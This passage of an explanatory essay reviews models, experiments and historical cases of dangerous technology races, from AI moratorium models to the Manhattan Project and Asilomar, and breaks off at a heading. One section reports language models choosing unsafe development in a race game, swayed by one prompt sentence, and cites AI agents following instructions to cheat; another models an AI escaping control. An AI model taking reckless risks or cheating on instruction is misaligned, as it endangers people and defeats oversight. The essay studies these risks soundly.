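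When news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop also survive. In another example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at 50 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent. The discount rate is 10 percent and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in any year of racing. Fudenberg and Koh don't specify the unit of time, so years are used here for clarity. The average delay would have to exceed 15 years for endless racing to be an equilibrium. A race this dangerous lasts only about a year on average before disaster, so slow news alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping in this example.

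When news travels faster, each firm would rather stop second, because it gains a little ground before it has to follow. This temptation shrinks as the delay in news gets shorter. If news travels fast enough, the firms' average overshoot falls towards zero as the delay does.

### Trust, and the temptation to wait for proof

Slow news does more harm when firms also doubt each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be what they call a "crazy" type, which never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is not of this type. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

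- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or never stop, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above about 17 percent, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival is unlikely to do so.

Even in the third zone, two rational firms might still race forever if the odds that the rival is rational are only just above the limit. At twice the limit, the chance of this is at most 25 percent.

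The trust required is much lower than 57 percent because racing in this example is so dangerous to the racers themselves. If the hazard were 0.55 a year instead of 1, rivals would race in every equilibrium unless trust exceeded about 44 percent.

Faster news can also undermine cooperation. For a firm with about 8 percent trust in its rival, the table gives the value of the firm's options in multiples of its current annual profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

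| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Both stop at once if rational | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first while the rival waits for proof | Race forever against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop at once does best by stopping too, because waiting for proof would take too long. With a delay of one year, waiting is better. But a rational rival reasons the same way, so neither stops and no proof ever appears. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either (1.07 against 1.18), so both race to disaster. Stopping first and counting on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to around six months. Slightly better monitoring can therefore be worse than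 poor monitoring, at least when trust is low and the firms had been able to agree on a date for stopping together.

The result depends on the assumptions that firms cannot restart once they stop and that stopping removes the danger completely. If firms could restart, they could threaten to resume the race, and that threat might support an earlier stop. If the danger remained after they stopped, a high but constant hazard would no longer restrain them, because they would face it either way. Only a hazard that kept growing would give them a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that firms already facing a high permanent risk have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer.

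### Two countries and a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead two countries to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of escaping control. A country that pauses takes no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and if an AI escapes control, each country loses *C*.

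Suppose the winner takes everything, so that *W* is 1, and luck plays a fairly small part. Between evenly matched countries, racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The thresholds in the paper's appendix then give these results:

| Cost of disaster (*C*) | Evenly matched countries | Leader with an 88% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
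| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When evenly matched countries could end up either both pausing or both racing, each should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence needed is at least 79 percent if *C* is 2, but only 20 percent if *C* is 5. A clear lead can make a mutual pause the only equilibrium, but it can also tempt the follower to race, because the leader's caution gives the follower a chance to win.

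The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is less demanding than a ban, because if both countries pause, one of them still wins and its AI is certain to be safe. Such a pause is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing than to giving up the technology. If a mutual ban brought neither country any benefit, a country would keep to it only if *C* were above about 5.7, compared with 1.6 for evenly matched countries in the original model.

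Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. These show concern, but none measures *C*, how governments weigh a disaster against winning. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's more modest conclusion, that racing isn't always in a country's interest, follows from the model and doesn't depend on the polls.

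### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know exactly where danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know that threshold. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at 1 euro each. Every chip contributed paid each group member 5 cents, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost 15 euros. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

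When students knew both the threshold and the loss, 8 of 10 groups avoided the disaster. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, all 10 groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group suffered the disaster, whether or not its members knew the size of the loss. Groups gave about 150 chips on average when they knew the threshold and fewer than 80 when they didn't.

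The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is known and the other nine members give 15 chips each, the tenth can save 15 euros by giving 15 chips that cost 6 euros. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. The person who gives it gains 15 cents from the lower risk plus the usual 5 cents, but the chip costs 1 euro once the cheap ones run out. The same chip is worth 2 euros to the whole group, so uncertainty about the threshold turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

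*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates that one more chip is worth its cost only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 15.8 chips. The study compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to the giver | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
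|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply where the theory predicted. The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster, while no group in the next condition avoided it. The results for the narrowest and widest conditions match those from 2012 and may come from the same groups, so the new evidence comes mainly from the three conditions between them.

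Barrett had earlier argued, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, that a known threshold can make a treaty enforce itself, because the consequences of crossing it are enough to deter countries from breaking the treaty. This may be too optimistic for a technology race. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single student had given much less than promised. One reckless firm can cause the same failure in a race, and the other firms can't make up for it as the other students could, by giving more chips.

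An unknown threshold doesn't always rule out cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms may stop even when the hazard represents an unknown level of technology that triggers a disaster. In both cases, the choice depends on how much danger one more step adds compared with what it gains. When the possible thresholds are spread over a wide range, each step adds little danger and seems worth taking, even if taking all of them would almost certainly end badly. An uncertain threshold still seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that groups facing one cooperate more than groups with no threshold.

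### When rivals disagree about the danger

Barrett and Dannenberg's players all faced the same range of thresholds, and a wheel spun in plain view picked the actual one. The firms and countries in the models also agree about the hazard or the cost of disaster. Rivals in a real race may disagree, and neither the models nor the experiments directly test what would happen then, though the thresholds give some idea.

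In the earlier two-firm example, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 2.5 percent a year. If one firm thinks the hazard is 4 percent and the other thinks it is 8, both would still pace with a willing rival. But a firm that thinks the hazard is 1 percent prefers to race even if it trusts its rival completely. Openness about what each firm is building wouldn't change its mind, because it doubts the danger. The average opinion in an industry therefore matters less than the opinion of the least worried firm able to race.

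A firm with this opinion behaves much like Fudenberg and Koh's "crazy" type, although it may be rational given its beliefs. Worried firms need to know how likely a rival is to hold this opinion, because otherwise they may race against one that secretly shares their fears.

Talking about the danger may not be enough, because rivals have reasons to mislead each other. When the threshold was uncertain, students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment proposed group targets averaging about 166 chips and pledged nearly 16 each, then gave fewer than 8. Many said they had chosen their proposals to get others to contribute. A firm could likewise exaggerate the danger to slow a rival down, or play it down to justify its own speed. Research that both sides trust could help more, particularly if it shows where danger begins. But the experiments suggest that reducing the uncertainty slightly may change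 nothing, since groups did no better when the range of thresholds shrank from 100 chips to 20.

Rivals might also cooperate without agreeing about the danger if they had less to gain from winning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched countries might disagree about the harm from a disaster, with one rating it at 10 and the other at 1. If the winner takes everything, the more worried country pauses and the other races. The chance of disaster falls only from 15 to about 12 percent, and the less worried country will probably win. If the loser instead got 40 percent of the value of a safe win, the less worried country would do better by pausing too, even though it still thought the danger was small.

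## How people and firms behave under competition

In models of racing and pacing, competitors work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Researchers have studied actual behavior by putting people in small artificial races, comparing people who face a rival with people who don't, and searching the records of real industries. Their findings on how much competition matters differ widely, partly because they measured different things.

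### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han asked pairs of people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more within the round, with 2.4 points against a Safe rival's 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

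The winner then risked losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of ending with nothing. Losers kept their small earnings however they had played.

Suppose players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, two Safe players can expect 59 points each. A player who switches to Unsafe against a Safe rival can expect 121.6(1 − *m*) points, where *m* is the maximum risk. This is more than 59 when *m* is below about 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, a Safe player can expect 5.4 points and an Unsafe player 68(1 − *m*), so Unsafe is better until *m* reaches about 0.921. Both playing Unsafe is therefore the only equilibrium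 when *m* is below 0.515. Between 0.515 and 0.921, both playing Safe is also an equilibrium, and above 0.921 it is the only one.

At 60 and 90 percent, the race resembles a stag hunt, but the two cases call for very different amounts of trust. The table compares the confidence these payoffs require with what 338 participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Confidence in the rival needed to play Safe | Unsafe choices |
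|---|---|---|
| 10% | No amount is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 3% | 56% |

Players who cared only about their earnings would have been far more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the actual players chose Unsafe equally often at both. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison, recording their prediction before they collected the data. They had also predicted that players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the data didn't support that either.

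The players may have had better options than the two fixed strategies. A player can choose Unsafe in the first round and copy the rival from then on. Against a rival who always plays Safe, this wins the race by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of losing everything over nine rounds is only 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. If players can use such strategies, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. This result depends heavily on the whole prize going to whoever is ahead, even slightly, much like the rule in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

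Participants played Unsafe less often at 60 and 90 percent risk than at 10 percent, but this is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent risk group after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent risk group. After they adjusted for nationality, other characteristics and the influence of paired players on each other, chance could explain the difference.

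### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han found neither of the effects they predicted, and then looked at how choices changed during the race. Such a search can turn up patterns by chance, so its results need confirmation in new data.

Players chose Unsafe more often if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. In a second analysis, which allowed each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The lower figure may understate the effect, because two players who copy each other's Unsafe moves will also have a high baseline rate.

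The paper's title comes from the idea that falling behind leads to Unsafe play, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that ignored the players' previous combination of moves found no clear effect of position.

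Players may still take more risks when they are behind. Unsafe choices move players forward, so reckless players tend to be in the lead, which could hide the effect. Fernández Domingos and Han review other experiments on contests, which have often found that people gamble more when they are unlikely to win. This also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a weak team drops its precautions because it can't win otherwise.

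The larger problem with applying the experiment to real races is that every participant had a rival, so the results can't show whether competition made people less careful. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so participants never had to weigh their own gain against a stranger's safety. The experiment therefore tests prudence under competition, but not moral restraint or how people act when their risks fall on others.

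### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the human participants had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Players behaved very differently from one another, which these averages don't show. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time overall, but it did so on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10 percent and on almost none when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe at any risk level. Human players differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Their choices were also hard to predict. A statistical model that used the rival's last move, the gap between the players,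 the risk level and two other facts about the race scored 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

Pham and colleagues also added a sentence to some of the models' prompts that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The rules stayed the same, but moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

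It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models may do much better, but a legal move doesn't show that a player understands its consequences. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time in races with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, but each figure comes from only thirty races.

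This is weak evidence of how the managers of AI firms behave, and Pham and colleagues don't present the game as a model of real firms. It is more relevant to firms that might let AI systems make development decisions. Köbis and colleagues found that AI agents followed instructions to cheat more readily than people did, and in the game one sentence about an executive's character had more influence than the stated risk usually did. A firm's caution could therefore depend on who writes the prompt. If several rivals used the same model with similar instructions, they might all be careful or all be reckless, whereas a group of human managers will usually include both careful and reckless people.

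### Forty-five tests of competition and morality

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether competition itself changes behaviour by comparing people who faced a rival with people who didn't. Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment to make this comparison, and 18,123 people were randomly assigned to the experiments. The paper reported every result, so the average isn't skewed by journals' tendency to favour striking findings.

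The teams interpreted the question differently. One team measured how much people exaggerated the number of puzzles they had solved. People earned 10 pence for each puzzle they claimed, and those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. In another experiment, people moved sliders on a screen, either for no reward or in competition for a £10 prize, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

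On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If the results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive version would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the other version about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. The average effect shrank to about 0.066 standard deviations when Huber and colleagues allowed for unequal dropout rates between the two versions in four experiments.

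The effect varied greatly between designs. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A single run of one design picked from the 45 could be expected to give a result anywhere between −0.477 and 0.308. This is a reason for caution about any single experiment, including Falk and Szech's mouse markets.

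In 26 of the 45 designs, behaving badly improved a person's chance of winning, as cutting corners might in a technology race, while in the other 19 it made no difference to the contest. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect of competition between these groups, although 45 designs are too few to rule one out. Whether bad behaviour helped a person win, whether the winner received money and what kind of moral behaviour the team measured together explained only about 6 percent of the variation between designs.

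One of the teams found a possible explanation in its results. After a number-guessing contest, the losers became more dishonest by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change, according to The Conversation (2023). This resembles the finding about falling behind in the experimental race, but both came from exploratory analyses, and nobody had yet repeated the contest result. The behaviour also differs, because a player who is behind in a race can still win by taking a risk, whereas these people had already lost when they cheated.

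The average of −0.086 could understate the effect in an industry, because the participants competed briefly against strangers for small sums, and no investor or manager was pressing them to win. It could also overstate the effect, because people who cheat for a few pence in an anonymous online task might be more careful if somebody could get hurt.

### Scientists racing to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first to publish a shape gets most of the credit. A scientist who takes longer can produce a more accurate structure but may lose the race. Important proteins should attract more competitors, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important work and do it least well.

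The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, made the prediction testable. It records when teams worked on the same protein, and it scores each structure on objective measures such as the finest detail the experiment could detect. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other researchers would cite its structure, using facts that scientists knew before they began, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein.

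Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. That is a 60 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 7 to 11 percent. Scientists finished the more important structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein checked whether quality was lower because important proteins are harder to study, rather than because of competition. Adjusting for measures of difficulty barely changed the results. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose government funding requires them to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with over 80 percent of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less steeply with importance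 in these groups, which suggests that difficulty was not the whole explanation and that the desire to be first was part of the cause. The groups may differ from university laboratories in other ways, though, such as equipment and methods.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers in several fields. The researchers reported that they would work faster and make fewer quality checks when they expected more competition. What researchers say they would do is weaker evidence than what they actually did, but random assignment rules out the possibility that the more competitive projects were also the more difficult ones.

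The gap of 0.7 standard deviations is between very important proteins and unimportant ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding one competitor. Actual races can't explain the whole gap, because they were only 4 percentage points more common among the important proteins and each race would have had to lower quality by an impossible amount. If competition caused most of the gap, it did so mainly through fear of rivals who might not have existed. Laboratories keep their progress secret, so a scientist without a competitor may still hurry. Firms in a technology race could also hurry unnecessarily if they can't see how far ahead they are.

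Rushed work in this field was expensive, but later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by producing better versions of the same structures. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeated experiments, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. They note that it would have been cheaper for the first team to work more slowly and carefully. If a firm releases a dangerous product, however, others may not get the chance to correct it.

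### Inspectors who can lose their customers

Poor protein structures mainly harm other scientists, while lenient vehicle inspections harm people who never chose to deal with the inspector, since everyone breathes the exhaust of cars that should have failed. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied such inspections in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Private garages carried out the tests, and limits on what they could charge made it hard to compete on price, but they could attract drivers illegally by passing cars that should have failed.

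Inspection facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Bennett and colleagues argue that drivers who can easily go elsewhere pressure inspectors to be lenient. New facilities also seem to have used leniency to build business.

Nobody assigned competitors to these garages at random, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Areas with many garages might, for example, have newer or better-maintained cars. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because being strict lost a garage more customers where drivers had alternatives. Bennett and colleagues also had the advantage of comparing thousands of firms doing the same job, while the Boeing 737 MAX investigation could cover only one company under pressure from one rival.

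The replacement argument has some force in this market, since a driver who fails at one garage may well pass at the next. But drivers won't always bother to go elsewhere, so each honest garage still keeps some polluting cars off the road, which reduces pollution a little.

### How large the effect is

The evidence supports a small average effect of competition on moral behaviour, and probably a larger one where carelessness helps people win and someone else suffers the consequences. The estimates of −0.086 and −0.7 standard deviations measure different things. The first reflects how people behaved after researchers added a rival at random. The second compares the quality of finished work across projects that differed in importance as well as in competition.

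Even a small effect could matter if everyone has to hold back. In the earlier example of four firms that are each 60 percent likely to stop, all four stop about 13 percent of the time. If competition lowered each firm's willingness to stop by 0.086 standard deviations on a bell curve, each firm's chance of stopping would fall to just under 57 percent. The chance that all four stop would fall to about 10 percent, a drop of roughly a fifth. This assumes that firms respond as online participants did, which nobody has tested.

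Fernández Domingos and Han write that direct evidence on unsafe technology races is limited. Two changes to their experiment could fill part of the gap. Some participants would develop the technology alone, with the same rewards for speed, and a setback would destroy money meant for a charity. Comparing participants with and without a rival would then show how competition affects people's willingness to endanger others. If setbacks harmed the charity in some races and the player in others, the experiment would also show whether people take more risks when others bear the losses.

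Evidence about firms will be harder to get. The Protein Data Bank scores thousands of finished structures, and garages test millions of cars, but a race for a dangerous technology may have only a handful of leading firms and no accident on the scale that people fear. Researchers could instead track how long each firm tests its products and whether it cuts testing short when a rival is about to release something similar. They would need comparable records of each firm's tests, most of which belong to the firms.

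## What earlier races between states show

Governments have raced one another for dangerous technologies before, and many of the records are now open. In most of the experiments described so far, people decided separately, whereas government officials discuss a rival together and then act as one. Deciding as a group may itself affect their choices.

### Groups against groups

Psychologists have used the prisoner's dilemma to compare how individuals and groups compete. In one version two people play each other, and in the other two small groups play after the members of each discuss their choice. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of this kind and found that groups generally compete more than individuals. A later paper, *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, calls the finding robust.

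The two causes with the most support are greed and fear. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two firms, greed is the wish to gain the extra 2 from racing while the rival holds back, and fear is the wish to avoid losing 1 by holding back while the rival races. Group members encourage one another to go for the gain, and people expect worse treatment from a group than from a single person. Psychologists have also pointed to anonymity, since the other side can't tell who proposed cheating, and to loyalty, since a member who would give way if she were acting only for herself may feel she owes her side a win. Diffusion of responsibility may also contribute, because each member can see the choice as everyone's.

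Wildschut and colleagues found a larger gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals when the conflict of interest was severe and when group members decided jointly. The gap was also larger when the two sides could talk freely, perhaps because individuals use talk to make promises to each other, while groups don't believe each other's promises. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate than when they had it always cooperate. Groups seem to take advantage of an opponent that never retaliates, so a state that holds back unconditionally may get less in return than a person would.

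Accountability to one's own side can make matters worse. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* links accountability to more competition between groups, because it holds people to their own side's interests. A minister who must defend a concession to voters faces the same pressure, and she is not accountable to the people abroad whom a weapon or an accident would hurt.

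These experiments support at most a suspicion that states start from a worse position than their citizens would. Most of the participants came from individualistic countries such as the United States and the Netherlands, although researchers have also found the effect in Japan, in negotiations and outside the laboratory. A laboratory group usually lasts an hour, whereas governments deal with each other for decades and employ specialists to maintain agreements, which should favour reciprocity. Governments also have no court above them and far more to lose. Finally, the experiments measure how groups treat their opponents, but much of the harm from a technology race would fall on people outside it.

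### The secret that physicists couldn't keep in 1939

In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction might sustain itself and make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote on 2 February to warn Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a request for secrecy might follow. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews.

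By mid-March, Joliot's group and the one at Columbia University, where Szilard worked alongside Enrico Fermi, had each found the neutrons. The French published their result, while the Columbia physicists sent their papers to a journal but asked it to wait. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris, proposing that journals receive papers as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to support the plan. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and on 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases.

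Weart gives several reasons for their decision. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, while nuclear power looked much closer, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard and hadn't mentioned secrecy. Finally, they had heard that an American news service had already reported the discovery, though the story was actually about a different, harmless effect.

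The French could see what other laboratories published but not what they withheld. They hurried to be first because they believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same question. In fact, only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, and it was holding back its papers while it waited for the French.

Joliot told Szilard on 19 April that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. This is how someone in a stag hunt would reason, though it was also easy to say because he had already published. He thought the danger was remote and the pact unlikely to hold. Nothing in the correspondence suggests that he cared little about the victims of a future war, who might well have been French.

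Frédéric Joliot's April 1939 paper on nuclear fission helped start the race for an atomic bomb that Leo Szilard feared. It prompted a British physicist, several German physicists and perhaps some Soviet scientists to alert their governments.

A US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused to take part. A year later, American physicists managed to censor themselves without a government order. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones and planned to publish them later with their original dates. Physicists no longer had to trust their competitors to withhold results, because hardly anyone could publish without going through the editors. The war had also changed physicists' views. Ernest Lawrence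 of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Earlier that year, Fermi had reluctantly agreed to keep secret his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists mismeasured this absorption, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's finding might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

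But the secrecy of 1940 was a different kind of restraint from the pact of 1939, because Fermi and his colleagues kept working and hid their results from an enemy to stay ahead. The secrecy itself also revealed information. David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

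### After Germany dropped out

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to put the idea out of his mind. But he said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he worried other scientists, particularly Germans, might not share his scruples. He eventually joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, hoping to deter Hitler from using one.

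In 1942, Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb. Rotblat learned of this late in 1944 and left the Manhattan Project for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives the reasons others had for staying on the bomb project. The one he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat considered these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most of their colleagues were content to let somebody else decide how to use the work.

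Only that last attitude looks much like diffusion of responsibility. Fear for one's career is an incentive, and the argument about Japan is a moral reason, whether or not it was a good one. The proportions also come from one man, the person who left, who wrote down his impression forty years later.

Many who stayed may not have known that the German threat was over. In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government *The Franck Report*, a secret memorandum on the bomb's political consequences. They wrote that they had feared German progress "to the last day of the European war", which came more than four months after Rotblat sailed (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Rotblat could have told them, but the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that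 he was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover's hope that a refusal might influence colleagues depends on their hearing about it.

Franck and colleagues also expected the next race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck's group argued that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of preventing such a race, and that using the bomb on Japan without warning could destroy what trust existed. They proposed demonstrating it to the world in a desert or on a barren island instead. Ten days before their report, the government's Interim Committee had concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning,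 according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017).

The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who bore the immediate harm, had no part in the race with Germany that had justified the work. According to Holloway, Stalin's bomb project was fairly small until Hiroshima, and he put it on an emergency footing within two weeks. Work justified by a race with Germany, which had already stopped, therefore helped to start a race with the Soviet Union. It is doubtful that a demonstration and an offer of shared control would have stopped Stalin. His spies had already told him a good deal, and Franck and colleagues were assuming that both sides were in something like a stag hunt.

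### Biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other researchers published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. Several of the signatories were among the people best placed to do those experiments.

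The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. The most worrying experiments still had to wait, but others could go ahead in sealed laboratories or with bacteria too weak to survive outside. Historians have found no clear case of a laboratory that worked openly breaking the moratorium.

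Several things made the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments easier to maintain than secrecy about fission. Few laboratories had the skill to do the experiments, and they often depended on one another for enzymes and bacterial strains. Academic biologists had little to gain from a secret experiment, because they were rewarded for publishing, which would have exposed the breach. Researchers and technicians were also the first people at risk. The moratorium was narrow, and laboratories that complied lost about seven months. In the United States, most of the money came from the National Institutes of Health, which made the safety rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

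The biologists were competing, but nobody's survival or fortune depended on winning during those seven months. By 1977, however, several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, and the episode became public only later that year. The breach was minor, but it happened when winning had become more valuable and the experiment could stay hidden for a while.

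### A ban without inspection

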